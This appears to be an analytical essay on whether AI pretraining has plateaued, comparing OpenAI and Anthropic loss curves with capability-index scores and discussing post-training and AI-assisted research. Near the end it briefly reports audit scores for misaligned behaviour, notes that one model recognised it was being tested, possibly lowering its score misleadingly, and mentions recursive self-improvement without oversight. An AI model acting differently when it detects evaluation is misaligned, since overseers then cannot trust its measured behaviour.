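### The reports of a slowdown in 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left that year, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

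The news articles mostly did not distinguish the claim that loss had stopped falling as models grew from the claim that loss was still falling as expected but the finished models gained little from it. Only the second claim would suggest a bottleneck in a later stage.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and its loss contradicts the first claim. According to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among the model's developers, OpenAI counts each whole version number as a hundredfold increase in scale, which makes GPT-4.5 roughly ten times the scale of GPT-4. On OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of the training data, GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, compared with about 0.91 for GPT-4, so its perplexity was about 3% lower.

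Increasing scale tenfold therefore brought a real but small gain. These are diminishing returns within pretraining, like those in the Chinchilla formula, and explaining them doesn't require a bottleneck in a later stage.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that perplexity is the best single measure of progress in building more intelligent models, and he published OpenAI's own figures as a first step. The losses below for the two oldest models come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the rest come from a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column converts each loss to perplexity.

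| Base model | Pretraining loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the series two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two connected straight lines to the losses, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fitting method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

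Most of the earlier decline in loss came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so loss fell by less than 0.022 a year after GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. OpenAI's pretraining therefore looked stuck over that period, except for GPT-4.5.

Part of the flat stretch may be an artefact. OpenAI switched to a new tokeniser with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures do not correct for this. If the new tokeniser split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more of the text and be harder to predict, so a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.958 instead of 0.91. This could hide a real improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI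 acknowledges that its held-out data set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break.

In *gw's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the research it had accumulated, and, once it had a working recipe, used computing capacity that was already available. The steep decline would then partly reflect catching up, and extrapolating it would be a mistake. Pachocki is more optimistic and thinks a similar burst of advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027.

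### Dates are not investment

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka takes the curve as confirmation that pretraining still works, but he would like to see it plotted against training compute. Diminishing returns and plateaus describe how gains change with investment, whereas the curve shows only how loss changes over time. If GPT-5.2 used little more pretraining compute than GPT-4, their similar losses are not evidence about the returns to compute. If it used thirty times as much, pretraining had come close to a plateau. The steep part of the curve is also ambiguous, because it could reflect better methods, much more compute, or both.

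There are some signs that training methods matter a great deal. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had each used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, many far fewer. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about a fiftieth of the operations. If better algorithms can replace this much compute, a developer that runs into diminishing returns with one training recipe can switch to a more efficient one. It was fair to say that OpenAI's pretraining improved slowly from 2023 to 2025, but that has not been true in 2026.

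### Models with equal losses and unequal abilities

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answers Pachocki with Anthropic's own figures. He values the loss as a research tool but stresses that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. To show how much the loss misses, he compares it with a broad measure of the finished model.

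That measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which the research organisation Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks into one score. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, and estimates a capability C for every model m along with a difficulty D and a steepness α for every benchmark b:

$$\text{score}_{m,b} \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)}}$$

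A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The curve relating capability to score flattens near 0% and 100%, so the last few points on an easy test indicate a larger gain in capability than the same number in the middle. This weighting corrects for much of the distortion from floors and ceilings, provided some benchmarks are still hard for the best models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 on Epoch's public scale, and GPT-5 is at 150.

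According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes, Anthropic adds its own private benchmarks to the index, and few of them overlap with the public data. Scores on the two versions are therefore not directly comparable. The table uses Anthropic's version throughout, with the values that 机器之心 reports.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
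| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that each company measures the loss on its own code, so Anthropic's loss of 0.279 and OpenAI's loss of 0.904 do not mean that Anthropic's pretraining is better.

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than GPT-4o but lacked this training, and it gained only 10 points. At Anthropic, two successive upgrades added 10.5 points in total with no measurable change in the loss.

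This is strong evidence that a finished model can improve even if pretraining doesn't. In 2024, post-training seems to have limited both companies' models more than pretraining did, because the base models had much more ability than the finished models used.

These results don't show that reinforcement learning is worth twice as much as pretraining, because the two upgrades differ in size by any measure and nobody has published the resources either required. OpenAI also hasn't published results for a model with both upgrades, which would show whether they interact. GPT-4.5 with o3's reinforcement learning would score 159 if the gains added up, or more if the stages are complementary, as they were in the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues. GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, but OpenAI had also changed its post-training by then.

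### What else differs between these models

Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. GPT-4o replies almost at once, while o3 may write thousands of tokens first. Part of the 22 points therefore comes from the extra compute used on each question, although o3 had to learn to use the extra tokens through reinforcement learning.

The base models could have differed despite their equal losses. Mid-training on mathematics, which raised Olmo 3's maths score by 21 points, might barely change a loss measured on company code. Some of the gain between two Sonnet models could have come from a change of that kind.

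A higher loss also does not always mean a worse starting point. Kaplan lists several ways a developer could raise the measured loss without weakening the final model, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding other training objectives, or letting the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. In the experiments with a constant learning rate, for example, the models did worse before supervised fine-tuning but better after it. Such details alone probably can't explain a difference of 0.028, as between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, but they could explain a difference of 0.002.

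The index may also favour the skills that reinforcement learning teaches. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability around the time reasoning models appeared. It found none in WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning tasks in which models have only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use other tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. GPT-4.5 might have compared better with o3 on an index that gave more weight to such tasks, or to general knowledge and writing.

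### A faster fall in loss without faster progress

If pretraining had been holding models back, they should have improved faster when pretraining accelerated in 2026. According to Techkoll, METR finds no corresponding break in the trend of either the ECI or its own capability index, the MCI.

Anthropic's figures for OpenAI's models show the same pattern more starkly, with slower gains in the period when pretraining improved more. In the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and the index rose by 2.0 points a month. In the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.141 and the index rose by 1.4 points a month. These averages depend heavily on the choice of models, since o3 came at the end of an unusually fast year.

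A bottleneck in post-training could produce this pattern, which is the closest thing to one in the published record. But the index kept rising at a good pace, and under a strict bottleneck that would happen only if post-training was improving just as fast.

METR's researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed another explanation on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in the quality of their base models and in how well they use additional output tokens. Models can use many tokens on both the ECI and the MCI, so using them better raises the scores even when the loss stays the same. The balance between these two strengths has changed over time in OpenAI's models. If the gains of 2024 and 2025 came mostly from better use of tokens and those of 2026 mostly from better base models, the index could rise steadily while the loss first stalled and then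 fell sharply. The three present this only as a hypothesis, in a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

Timing could also matter, because developers measure the loss at the end of pretraining but the index after all later training, and they may need several rounds of reinforcement learning to get the most out of a new base model. There is also no established conversion between the two scales, so a straight line in one need not correspond to a straight line in the other. When the curve appeared, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would emerge at which loss.

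### Anthropic's own record

Anthropic's series includes three internal models that it had not released by early December 2026. These figures for some of Anthropic's models come from 机器之心.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
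| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The index rose by 1.3 points a month between the two Sonnet models, 1.8 from the later Sonnet to Fable 5, and 2.5 from Fable 5 to Opus 5.5. The series shows no sign of a plateau, although the last interval is only three months long. The recent gains are larger if the internal models are included.

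METR also sees Anthropic's loss falling faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The total declines since mid-2024 are surprisingly similar. OpenAI's loss fell by 16% from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's fell by 15% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the part of the loss that no model can remove differs between the two collections of code.

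The recent models also show that pretraining alone does not determine the result. The August internal model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower on the index. Its loss nearly matched that of Fable 5.2 (0.238 against 0.237), yet Fable 5.2 scored 3.6 points higher.

Epoch AI's public index likewise shows no sign of levelling off. Its scores rise from 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, and for most of that year OpenAI's pretraining loss was still flat. However, each score has an uncertainty of several points (the range for GPT-5.3 Codex is 153.7 to 159.7), so a pause of two or three months or a slowdown that had only just begun could easily go unnoticed.

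### Developers rarely leave the other stages alone

A developer that finds a bottleneck has good reason to work on it, whereas the plateau argument treats the slow stage as fixed. OpenAI, for example, put its effort into reinforcement learning when larger base models brought little improvement, then returned to pretraining once it had solved its problems there. Someone looking only at the finished models would see fairly steady progress, even though each stage improved in bursts. Patel and Han's results with small models suggest that alternating between stages can work, since the gains from recipes and from data were mostly independent.

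Laboratories can also shift investment for reasons unrelated to returns. Pachocki proposes that they agree on limits to the pretraining loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that developers would respond by applying much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller base models. In his example, a limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but permitted the more capable o3. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has already announced that the company will delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If such delays become common, the loss may flatten for a while because laboratories chose to wait, and a flat curve will be even weaker evidence of a technical limit.

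Stages are also connected because developers use language models throughout the pipeline. A better base model gives reinforcement learning a better starting point, and it can also serve as a better rater and write better example answers. Suppose policy quality and rater quality combine according to the CES formula with ρ = −1, and both start at 1. Doubling policy quality alone raises output to 1.33. If the same improvement in pretraining also raises rater quality to 1.5, output reaches 1.71. An experiment that keeps the old rater therefore underestimates the upgrade's practical benefit.

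The gains from the larger verifier in *PRIME* make this plausible. Kaplan similarly says that models that monitor other models for misconduct should improve as pretraining improves.

He also offers preliminary evidence that better base models benefit more from similar post-training. Anthropic post-trained four recent Claude models at the same time, then scored their misaligned behaviour in automated audits, where lower is better. From smallest to largest, the scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may have made its score misleadingly low.

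Some limits remain even when the policy and its rater share a base model. The rater can inherit the same blind spots as the policy, and the three best judges in *OSReward* tended to fail on the same recordings. In fields where only a slow laboratory experiment or a person's considered opinion can show whether an answer is good, better pretraining may do little to speed up evaluation.

### The research process

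Amdahl's law also limits how fast developers can improve each stage, because research has its own steps, including choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. If programming takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project finishes only 1.56 times as fast.

Google DeepMind's experience in 2026 is consistent with such a limit. Decrypt reported in October that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. But in an interview published on 29 November, the company's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements can be true if improvements are getting harder to find, because the company may then need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace.

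Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo 3, calls this kind of progress lossy self-improvement. In his view, models are becoming central to the development of new models, but friction reduces the gain in every round. AI can automate only a narrow part of research, additional agents working in parallel add less and less, and experiments still compete for scarce compute. Whether progress levels off depends on how large these losses are. If each speed-up of research leads to another one half as large, the total approaches twice the first speed-up, but if each leads to a slightly larger one, progress keeps accelerating.

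Kaplan takes the second possibility seriously enough to argue that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He expects research productivity to rise so much that a company might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any training run. But he agrees that compute is perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all require a lot of it.

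Outsiders cannot yet settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

The history of the public index is also ambiguous. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best scores to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In a late-2026 comment in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separates the trend by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The two accelerations were about the same size. Many people attribute Anthropic's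 to coding agents that help with AI research, but nobody credits agents with OpenAI's, which happened when agents were much weaker. Anthropic may have scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI. In that case, its acceleration came from upgrading a neglected training stage and is not evidence that AI has sped up research.
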